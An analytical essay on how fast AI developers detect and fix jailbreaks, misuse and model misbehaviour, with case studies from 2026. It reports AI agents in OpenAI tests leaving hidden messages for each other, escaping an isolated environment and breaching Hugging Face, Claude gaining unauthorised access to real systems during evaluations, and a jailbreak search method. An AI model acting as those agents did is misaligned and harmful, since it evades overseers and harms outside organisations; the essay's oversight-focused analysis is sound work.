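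Later work has tried to keep defences current without waiting for someone to supply examples. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled ten months of dated jailbreaks and harmless requests from 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own labels, with no new human ones, cut the share of missed attacks from 4% to 0.3%, with one harmless request in a thousand wrongly flagged. This works because most jailbreaks in the collection changed gradually. The old detector can miss a completely new type, which then never enters the new training data as an attack, so Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer other harmful questions. They also assumed, optimistically, that attackers don't know about the detector or try to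 get round it.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a system that treats unfamiliar prompts as possible attacks and learns from them. In tests with ten types of jailbreak, the system needed a median of two updates to block them completely. Afterwards, it scored 85% on familiar material, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, so the updates had not made it a reliable filter in general.

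How many days a defence takes to respond to a new attack depends on how often it is updated. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that refreshes its knowledge of jailbreaks on a schedule set by the user, such as weekly or monthly. An attack that appears at a random time would wait an average of three and a half days for a weekly refresh and about 15 days for a monthly one. At 40 misuses a day, about 140 would occur before the weekly refresh and 600 before the monthly one, however good the update is.

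Figures from real deployments are rarer, but *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports some from an automated system at the Chinese security company Sangfor. Once staff confirm a new threat, AI agents generate training examples, check them, retrain the company's classifier and test the result. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without a human taking over.

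Those hours don't cover the whole exposure window. The system looks for kinds of harmful request that nobody has named yet by finding clusters of unusual conversations, and it alerts staff only when a cluster reaches 30. If a kind of request appeared once a week, staff would not be alerted for about seven months, unless a customer complained first. The threshold is sensible because it spares staff from chasing noise, but for rare and serious misuse it could matter far more than saving a day in retraining.

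Automation also gives attackers a new target. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that they can corrupt the rapid-response process and leave the updated classifier with severe failures. A human check before release may be worth the delay.

### A safety argument that depends on response time

Besides allowing more harm, a slow response can undermine a developer's reason for believing that its model is safe to release at all. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help novices cause large-scale harm.

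The argument begins with a test of the safeguards. The developer pays skilled testers to extract answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each success takes them. It then feeds these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant adds to the existing risk. The basic calculation for annual risk is:

**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

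In this formula, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who has spent time t. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

Safeguards lower the risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice using an unprotected assistant would reach a certain chance of success after 10 days of work. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice needs 30 days to reach the same chance, and anyone who gives up sooner never reaches it. A universal jailbreak removes the 20-day delay for anyone who has it.

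Clymer and colleagues simulated this worst case. In their simulation, novices begin attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment the safeguards stop working completely. Novices already partway through an attempt then progress faster. The estimated risk rises because more attempts succeed, but not immediately, since causing this kind of harm takes a long time even with full help. In their example, the estimated risk took three months to cross the threshold the developer had set.

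The imaginary developer promises to correct any dangerous deployment within one month of seeing that the risk is on course to reach the threshold. It can strengthen the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the assistant. The argument holds because one month is shorter than three months. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, a placeholder for a conservative estimate of how long a real developer would need.

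The two periods start at different moments, though. The three months run from the appearance of the jailbreak, and the one month runs from the developer's recognition of the danger. That leaves two months for noticing. A developer that always repaired its safeguards within a month but took ten weeks to discover a jailbreak would break the argument without ever missing its promised deadline. In general:

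**Time to detect + time to correct < time until the risk crosses the threshold**

Restricting access counts as a correction, so a developer doesn't need to be certain that it can fix every jailbreak if it can withdraw the assistant quickly and is willing to do so while customers are paying for it.

The tests also depend on a second response time, which is how quickly the developer patches jailbreaks. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so a novice who finds one can use it only briefly. To match this, the developer patches each jailbreak found in the tests after 24 hours or three successful requests, whichever comes first. The example assumes that a novice couldn't make use of more than three answers a day. If real patching took a week, the same novice could collect 21 useful answers from one jailbreak, and the tests would have overstated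 the strength of the safeguards.

The example cites only the developer's own procedural policy as evidence that the developer will act within a month, but gives much more support for the threshold and the tests. A record of past responses would be more convincing, as would timed exercises, which Clymer and colleagues recommend running before release. An auditor could compare the response times from either with the month assumed in the argument to check whether the claimed margin exists.

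The three-month figure comes from example settings in an uplift model that Clymer and colleagues describe as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, so it should not become a standard. It would be shorter for a threat that needs less time or an AI model that gives more help. They say one month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open question.

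### When there is nothing left to stop

Some harm is complete before a developer can respond. When Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response, they thought it might be inadequate where a single harmful output could directly cause substantial damage. Rapid response suits misuse that requires a long series of exchanges, because the developer can interrupt the series. It also helps if people tend to try new jailbreaks on trivial requests, such as getting a model to swear, because the developer then has a chance to see the method before someone uses it to get help with a weapon.

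A faster response can lower the chance of irreversible harm. If a jailbreak would lead to a catastrophe once every 1,000 days on average, leaving it open for 30 days carries a risk of about 3%, while closing it after three days lowers the risk to about 0.3%. This large benefit depends on the developer learning of the jailbreak before a catastrophe, for example from a friendly researcher. If the developer first learns of it from the catastrophe, even a one-hour fix can prevent only later ones, so for irreversible harms, safeguards that work from the start matter much more than repairs.

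The benefit of a fast response has a clearer limit when weights are released or stolen. The safety case covers only models used through the developer's own service, where the developer can retrain a classifier or close an account. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere and remove its protections. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. It may still be worth detecting a theft quickly, before the thief has copied everything, and warning those at risk. Once the weights have been copied, the developer can't end the exposure window, and a short time to fix on its hosted service isn't evidence that the copies are safe.

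The same applies on a smaller scale to answers a user has already saved. Closing the account prevents further help, but the user still has the instructions.

A quick fix also prevents less harm when attackers have alternatives. The uplift model compares the assistant with what people could do without it. If an attacker can switch to an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, blocking a jailbreak on the first model shifts some of the misuse to the other one, so the fix prevents less misuse than the 40-a-day calculation implies. How much less depends on how easily attackers can switch, which a developer's response times don't measure.

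### Speeding up the wrong step

Hospitals have tried to save lives by treating heart attacks faster, and the results are a reason to be cautious about measuring only one part of a process. In a common type of severe heart attack, a clot blocks an artery, and doctors can reopen it by inflating a small balloon inside. The time between the patient's arrival and this treatment is called door-to-balloon time. US guidelines recommended keeping it to 90 minutes or less.

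Menees and colleagues examined 96,738 such patients at 515 US hospitals, in a study summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Shows D2B Times for STEMI Have Improved* (2013). Median door-to-balloon time fell from 83 minutes in 2005–2006 to 67 minutes in 2008–2009, and the share of patients treated within 90 minutes rose from 59.7% to 83.1%. The in-hospital death rate went from 4.8% to 4.7%, or from 5.0% to 4.7% after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Neither change was statistically significant.

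Their explanation was that damage to the heart muscle begins when the artery closes, often long before the patient reaches hospital. As hospitals treat patients faster, the time before arrival makes up more of the total delay. Journal Watch (2013) quotes their doubts about door-to-balloon time "as a principal focus for performance measurement and public reporting".

A smaller study shows the same problem more directly. In *Health Care Quality Improvement for ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, an improvement programme cut median door-to-balloon time from 85 minutes to 78, but the median time from first symptoms to treatment stayed at about 213 minutes, and 2.9% of patients died in hospital both before and after.

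The minutes in hospital still seem to matter. Nallamothu, Normand and colleagues (2015), in *Relation between door-to-balloon times and mortality after primary percutaneous coronary intervention*, followed 150,116 procedures from 2005 to 2011. For individual patients, each 10 minutes saved was associated with about 8% lower odds of dying in hospital. Treatment got faster over the period, but the adjusted death rate for all patients rose slightly, from 4.7% to 5.3%. The yearly averages hid the benefit because hospitals were treating many more people, and the new mix of patients was at greater risk in ways that the adjustment apparently didn't capture. The study was observational, so some of the 8% may reflect differences between patients who were easy to treat quickly and those who were not.

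Both findings matter for AI developers. If response times across the industry halved and misuse kept rising, the extra speed might still have helped, because the models would also have become more capable and the attackers more numerous. Comparing similar incidents, some handled quickly and some slowly, would be more informative than comparing yearly totals. But a faster repair may also make little difference because most of the delay occurs at other stages. Truong and colleagues found signs of this on social media. Platforms reported typically acting within a day of being notified, but illegal content often stayed up for weeks or months, so much of the delay probably came before anyone flagged it.

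In the exposure-window calculation, a developer that takes 60 days to discover a jailbreak and seven to fix it allows 2,680 misuses, at the same rate of 40 a day. Cutting the repair time to three days would prevent 160 of them, or 6%. Halving the detection time would prevent 1,200, or 45%.

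## Time to detect misuse and model misbehaviour

The time to detect is often the response time most worth shortening, but it is also the hardest to measure. When a researcher reports a jailbreak by email, the date of the email marks the start of the time to fix. The developer has no such record of when misuse began, so it has to work out the date afterwards from its logs, if it kept them, and may revise that date as the investigation goes on.

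Undetected incidents are a bigger problem than reported ones that haven't been fixed. An analyst can at least record how long a reported jailbreak has been open, such as 40 days so far. An undetected incident has no known start or minimum duration, so every average of detection times leaves it out.

### Choosing a start and a stop

Several events could reasonably start or stop the clock:

| Event | Role | Main weakness |
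|---|---|---|
| First harmful act | Start | The developer learns the date only afterwards, and people may disagree about which act was harmful |
| First internal sign, such as an alert or an employee's observation | Start | A developer with little monitoring sees few signs, and sees them late |
| First outside report | Start | It leaves out the time before an outsider noticed |
| Automatic alert | Stop | Staff may ignore or dismiss it |
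| Human recognition | Stop | It depends on who in the company has to know |
| Correct understanding | Stop | It may come long after the danger has passed |

The first harmful act is the best starting point for estimating harm, because victims' exposure begins then. The first internal sign is a better starting point for judging how well a company handles evidence its own systems have already produced. The most useful end point is usually when a person recognises the problem, because an alert doesn't protect anyone until someone reads it, and a full understanding can take weeks that make no difference to the victims. But a company can recognise a problem and still misjudge it badly, so it helps to publish the dates of the alert, the recognition and the full understanding.

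### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The choice matters a great deal in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. Agents running on these models began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Some agents later reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

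| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a first known stray file to the software store | 90 |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 68 |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 54 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | 22 |
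| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the software store fails | 14 |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | 12 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | 11 |
| 11 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems | 8 |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends | 6 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI system | 3 |
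| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | 2 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests | 0 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly | |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | |

Depending on the start, OpenAI took 68, 14 or 8 days to detect the problem. Each figure is correct, but they answer different questions.

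The 68 days run from 12 May, when an agent sent the first message, asking whether another agent could upload a missing file. The agent used a password that OpenAI had given it, and the message did no harm by itself. Counting from that date therefore measures how long agents had been communicating without permission, which is useful for judging OpenAI's oversight of its models but overstates how long outsiders were in danger. The count could arguably start on 26 May instead, when agents created a repository on Hugging Face using access tokens that belonged to its users and that the agents had found exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, but it was already unauthorised use of other people's accounts.

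The 14 days are counted from a point when OpenAI knew that something was seriously wrong. Responders had found that someone or something had gained administrator access to the software store. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they found. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

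The 8-day figure counts from the compromise of Hugging Face. That is the natural starting point for measuring harm to outsiders, but it gives the most favourable of the three figures for OpenAI and leaves out every earlier chance to prevent the intrusion.

Agents first obtained administrator access on the evening of 26 June, and the monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June. If an automatic alert counts as detection, OpenAI detected that compromise within little more than a day. The responders linked the activity to a message board but advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board in early July, although an internal team had seen agents using it in late May. So a large part of the delay occurred because information that some employees had didn't reach others who needed it, a problem that more monitoring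 tools wouldn't have solved.

The detection time depends on whether the events from May to July count as one incident or two. If they were one incident, OpenAI detected it before anyone attacked Hugging Face and then failed to stop it. If the rebuild of the software store ended one incident and the renewed internet access of 8 July began another, OpenAI took 11 days to detect the second. A company could therefore improve its detection record by counting one incident, or its repair record by counting two. I would count one, since the agents were doing much the same thing in the same kind of test, but it matters more to set the counting rule before an incident happens.

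The moment of detection is also uncertain. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when an employee recognised the danger, so recognition could have taken up to about five and a half hours. Meanwhile, agents were reading 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI correctly understood the incident on 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

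An outside report doesn't provide a clear start time for measuring detection either. OpenAI had read Hugging Face's public notice by 17 July, three days before it understood its own part in the incident. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that nobody yet knew which model had powered the attack, so OpenAI had no indication that the report was about OpenAI.

Hugging Face was faster than OpenAI. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last agent action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the platform's security team had cut network access. That was about two and a half days after the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's alert came six days after the last agent action, so an alert five days sooner would not have shortened the attack on Hugging Face. It could, however, have protected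 OpenAI's own secrets.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this timeline. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, sent three researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the May dates and the dates of the 27 June and 19 July alerts. I see little reason to doubt these dates, since they embarrass the company, but a buyer or regulator shouldn't have to rely on that inference.

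### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic had a similar problem and had not detected it. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

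The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The review began on 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by 24 July it had found all three. It notified the victims from 27 July and published its account on 30 July, while it was still trying to reach one of them.

Anthropic doesn't give the day in April, so the longest detection time was between 85 and 114 days. It was one day when measured from the start of the review. The evidence was therefore easy to find once somebody looked, which makes the longer delay harder to excuse. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

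The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and without the review their cases might never have been detected. In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, apparently without anyone at Anthropic learning of it, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic's monitoring would have had to work within minutes to prevent much of that harm.

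Although even Anthropic's 85 days is longer than OpenAI's 68, these figures do not show that Anthropic detects problems more slowly. OpenAI was investigating an intrusion that the victim had already made public, while Anthropic went looking for incidents that no victim had reported. If Anthropic had not looked, its record would have shown no slow detections, and it would have seemed the safer company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also reported afterwards that its models had hacked real systems during testing. A developer that has reported no such incidents may have better controls, or it may not have searched.

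This can strongly distort a comparison. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents and identical monitoring, which catches 40 incidents after two days and 20 after 60 days, and misses the other 40. One developer does nothing more. The other also searches its old records and finds the 40 missed incidents, each after 200 days.

| | Incidents found | Median detection time | Mean detection time |
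|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 60 | 2 days | 21 days |
| Monitoring and a search of old records | 100 | 60 days | 93 days |

The developer that searched can now warn 40 more victims, but it looks 30 times slower by the median. Ranking companies on these figures would penalize them for searching. At a minimum, each company should publish, alongside its detection times, how many runs or conversations it searched, from which period, and how often. Anthropic's 141,006 is a figure of this kind, though it doesn't show how many incidents the search missed.

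A related distortion makes detection seem faster in the most recent months. In a report on the year to 31 December, an incident that began on 1 December can appear only if the company found it within 30 days, while one from January can appear even if detection took 11 months. Analysts can avoid this by giving every incident the same time to be detected. For instance, they can count only detections made within 90 days, and wait until 90 days have passed for every incident before comparing them.

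### Misuse by customers

Agents in a company's own tests leave complete records. Misuse by customers is more common. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish threat reports about accounts they have banned, but so far these reports are of little use for finding detection times.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity prices, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI details what the users asked for and how far their posts spread, but not when the misuse began, when it noticed the accounts or when it banned them. The closest date to a start is late 2025, when a connected network on X began claiming that ChatGPT user data had been compromised. None of the accounts making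 that claim appeared to have posted text generated by OpenAI's models, so detection time can't be estimated even roughly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. Those dates give a range for when the misuse stopped but not for when it began, so an operation that Anthropic ended in January could have been running for a week or a year.

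Even with better dates, it would be hard to decide when the clock should start for customer misuse, because much of the harm happens where the developer can't see it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) observes that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The clock could start when the user requests the posts, when they go online, or when people begin to read them. The request is probably the best choice, since it is in the developer's own logs and comes early enough for the developer to act. The same rule would work for the romance scam bot that Anthropic (2025) lists, where the developer may never learn who the first victim was.

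Banned users also come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one such case, an influence operation that was probably Russian. If a company uses the date of the original ban as its detection date, it will appear to have caught the new misuse before it started. Detection time needs to be measured separately for each return, starting from the first harmful request from the new accounts.

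It also matters who detected the problem. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says that concerning activity is found through detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. A partner's tip may lead to a ban within an hour, but that speed is weak evidence about the developer's own monitoring. Reports should give detection times separately for cases found inside and outside the company, with the number of each.

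A usable threat report would need only three dates per case: the first harmful request, the first alert or tip, and the ban. Developers might reasonably worry that exact dates would help attackers work out what gave them away. Giving only the week, or even the month, would reveal much less and would still distinguish a company that takes days from one that takes half a year.

### Detection time by type of failure

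People notice immediately when a system stops working, but they may not notice when it keeps working while doing the wrong thing. When the software store at OpenAI failed late on 4 July, responders were investigating the next day, but the agents whose activity caused the failure had been exchanging messages since May.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) quantified this difference by sorting 50 failures of AI systems into six types and recording how long each took to be discovered. Thirty-six of the failures came from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and news reports. Bajaj constructed the other 14 from anonymised patterns of failure in businesses, to add cases to types with few public examples.

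| Type of failure | Public incidents | Median time to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as an outage | 4 | 2 hours |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 72 hours |
| Model drift, an unannounced change in behaviour | 4 | 120 hours |
| Evaluation, in which the tests or monitors are themselves faulty | 5 | 720 hours |

The sixth type, failures of operating procedure, has no public incidents. Bajaj classed 19 of the 36 public cases (53%) as silent, meaning no alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, manual review or complaint.

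The order of the types is plausible, but the numbers are uncertain. A median of four or five incidents can change a lot when one more is added. Public records also over-represent severe cases that somebody eventually discovered, so the true times for quiet failures are probably longer. All five evaluation failures were silent, but Bajaj defines that category as cases in which the monitoring itself failed. A second expert classified 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on every type, which supports the classification but doesn't verify the detection times. The sample also extends well beyond frontier developers. It includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999, and nearly all of the safety failures would look unfamiliar to a team watching for biological misuse. For these reasons, the 72-hour figure shouldn't become a benchmark for AI developers.

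A company's median detection time across all incidents mostly reflects which types of incident it has had. If it records nine outages that each took two hours to notice and one case of dangerous misuse that took 60 days, its median is two hours. Anyone comparing developers should ask for the misuse and misbehaviour cases separately, though there will often be too few of them for a median to mean much.

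### Planted test cases

Staging the misuse is one way to avoid both the unknown start and the missing cases. A tester who knows what happened, and when, can measure how long the developer takes to notice. Suppose testers open 20 accounts over several months and use each to imitate a known kind of misuse, such as asking for help with a scam against invented victims. They record the time of the first harmful request on each account and wait up to 30 days for the developer to notice.

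If the developer detects 12 of the 20 test accounts within a day and five more within a week, but still hasn't detected the other three after 30 days, its median detection time is under a day and its miss rate is 15%. The developer can't calculate a miss rate from real incidents, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. With only 20 tests, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

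The result can also help estimate how many real cases the developer missed. If it caught 85% of the planted cases and 34 real ones in the same period, there were perhaps 40 real cases in total, and it missed six. This assumes that real misuse is as easy to detect as planted misuse. Skilled attackers try harder to hide than most testers do, so six is more likely to be too low than too high.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was adding "deception-based tripwires" and automated probers to its research environment. A tripwire is a decoy, such as a false password, that no legitimate program has a reason to touch. It can give an early sign of a real intrusion, but it doesn't show when the intrusion began. The probers are closer to planted cases, since OpenAI intends them to test regularly whether its controls are working.

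Planted cases would be a good check on OpenAI's goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. Because the clock starts at detection, the company could meet the goal every time while missing most of the activity. With a planted case, the response could be timed from the start of the activity.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitoring should now catch it. New planted cases, written by people who had not seen the detector, would be much stronger evidence. They would also test how staff respond to a page. The alert of 27 June reached the people on call, but they let the test continue. OpenAI now expects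 its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible change, and planted cases could be used to time the teams' response.

The people on call shouldn't know that a test case is planted, but someone senior has to know, so that the company doesn't ban an innocent customer or call the police. The staged activity must be incapable of real harm, which makes some of the most serious misuse difficult to imitate. Testers should also choose their hours at random, because tests run only on weekdays would not measure how quickly a company responds at weekends. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, and so did the worst of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

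Testers can plant only the kinds of cases they have thought of, and better test design can't remove that limitation. In April 2026, for example, hardly anyone would have written a test in which agents left notes for one another in a store of software packages. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the best available evidence is still how often a company searches its old records and what it finds. Someone outside the response team, such as an assessor embedded at the company, could run the tests and searches and keep the list of planted cases.

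## Time to fix a jailbreak and time to cut off access

A developer that knows about a jailbreak can repair the safeguard or cut off the misuser's access. A repair usually takes days or weeks, while closing an account takes seconds once somebody decides to do it. The two need separate response times because cutting off access can end the danger long before the repair is ready. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, users lost access within four days of the release, and the repaired version arrived 19 days after that.

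### The stages of a fix

A time to fix is the sum of several shorter periods, and a report can get stuck in any of them. In this invented case, a researcher emails a developer a working jailbreak on a Friday evening:

| Stage | What completes it | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The report reaches someone who can act on it | Day 3 |
| Acknowledgement | A person replies to the researcher | Day 4 |
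| Reproduction | The developer gets the jailbreak to work itself | Day 6 |
| Severity grading | The developer decides how dangerous it is | Day 8 |
| First mitigation | A rough block or restriction goes live | Day 9 |
| Full fix | A tested safeguard replaces the rough block | Day 20 |
| Retest | Someone outside the repair team tries the jailbreak again, with variations, and fails | Day 23 |

The company could advertise a one-day time to fix by counting from its own grading to the first mitigation. The time from the researcher's report to a successful retest was 23 days. Users had some protection from day 9 and better protection from day 20, so the full list of dates is more informative than any single total.

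An automated reply shouldn't count as an acknowledgement, because it arrives whether or not anyone reads the report. Reports often don't reach the right team, because developers frequently offer no clear way to contact it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave found.

A developer can reproduce a jailbreak more easily if it has kept the conversations in which the jailbreak appeared. For Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data so that it could research and mitigate jailbreaks, and it says the policy has real drawbacks with customers. Thirty days is short compared with some of the detection times in the previous section. If a customer misused a model for 85 days before anyone noticed, the first 55 days of conversations might already be gone, leaving the developer unable to tell when the misuse began.

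The severity grade affects every later stage, because staff handle the most severe reports first. If they grade a report too low, it may wait weeks for a fix that takes one day.

### What a developer changes

The quickest lasting fix is usually to retrain a classifier, which is separate from the model it protects. The developer adds examples of the jailbreak to the training data, checks the new classifier and swaps it in. Sangfor's automated system did this in 16 to 24 hours.

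Further training can teach the model itself to refuse without a classifier's help. This takes longer to do safely, because customers use the same model for other tasks and the developer has to check that it still does them well.

An account rule changes who may ask for something. Security professionals do penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) every day. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says it expects to block such tasks for all users until it has better controls to limit access to "known good actors". A developer that could already verify its users might respond to a jailbreak by blocking the risky function for everyone except verified professionals.

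None of these repairs removes the weakness the way correcting a faulty line of code can. A classifier learns from examples which requests to allow and which to block, and the boundary it learns is always approximate. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains how an attack method that AISI developed in February 2026 exploits this. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful requests, all of which the model refuses. Adding random distortions to the text lets some of them through, and the attacker uses the share that gets through as a score. The attacker then looks for wording that raises the score while reducing the distortion step by step, until the requests read normally and still succeed.

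Retraining the classifier changes what it blocks, so the old wording stops working, but the attacker can search for new wording that gets through. A fix therefore blocks only some later attempts, depending on how closely they resemble the attack in the training data. Time to fix alone makes a quick partial fix look better than a slower full one, so it should be reported with three other figures: how often the new safeguard blocks the original jailbreak, how often it blocks altered versions, and how many more harmless requests it refuses.

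### Fable 5: twenty-two days in June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reconstruct the following days from the accounts of people on both sides. The later dates come from Anthropic.

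| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Between 9 and 11 June | Amazon researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon notifies Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the US Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
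| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 16 June | Talks between the two sides reach an impasse |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The directive barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. Its other models stayed available.

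Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and about what Anthropic did when it heard.

The government's complaint is that Anthropic had a credible warning and didn't act on it. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an administration adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking described the company's opening position as "we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". CNAS wrote, more neutrally, that the directive came when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access".

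Anthropic considers the finding minor. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. A source close to Anthropic denied to Fox Business that the company had ever refused to fix anything, and said the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

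We can't establish from this who said what. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government never made the directive public. Most accounts of the calls come from unnamed people with an interest in the outcome. The times are more informative. Nobody could have trained, tested and released a new classifier in 90 minutes, so by Friday afternoon a demand to fix the model or withdraw it was in effect a demand to withdraw it. But Anthropic had probably known of Amazon's finding since at least the day before. That was enough time to put up a rough temporary block, which might have made the directive harder to justify, though neither side describes Anthropic doing so.

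The severity of the jailbreak depends on whether it is judged by what Amazon's researchers extracted or by the most that anyone could have extracted with it. Anthropic's comparison shows convincingly that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak opened the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, which would be far more serious, but they published no evidence for this. Anthropic says that the jailbreak exposed no such abilities, and that government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards found them extraordinarily strong. Trying the jailbreak on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find would have settled the disagreement. The public evidence favors Anthropic's view of the severity, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

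### Reading the Fable 5 response times

The time to fix was at most 20 to 22 days, from Amazon's notice to the model's return. Anthropic doesn't say when it finished the new classifier, which may have been ready earlier and waiting for the government's approval. The exposure window was less than four days, because nobody could use the jailbreak while the model was switched off. If Anthropic had kept the model running and taken just as long to fix it, the exposure window would have been up to 22 days.

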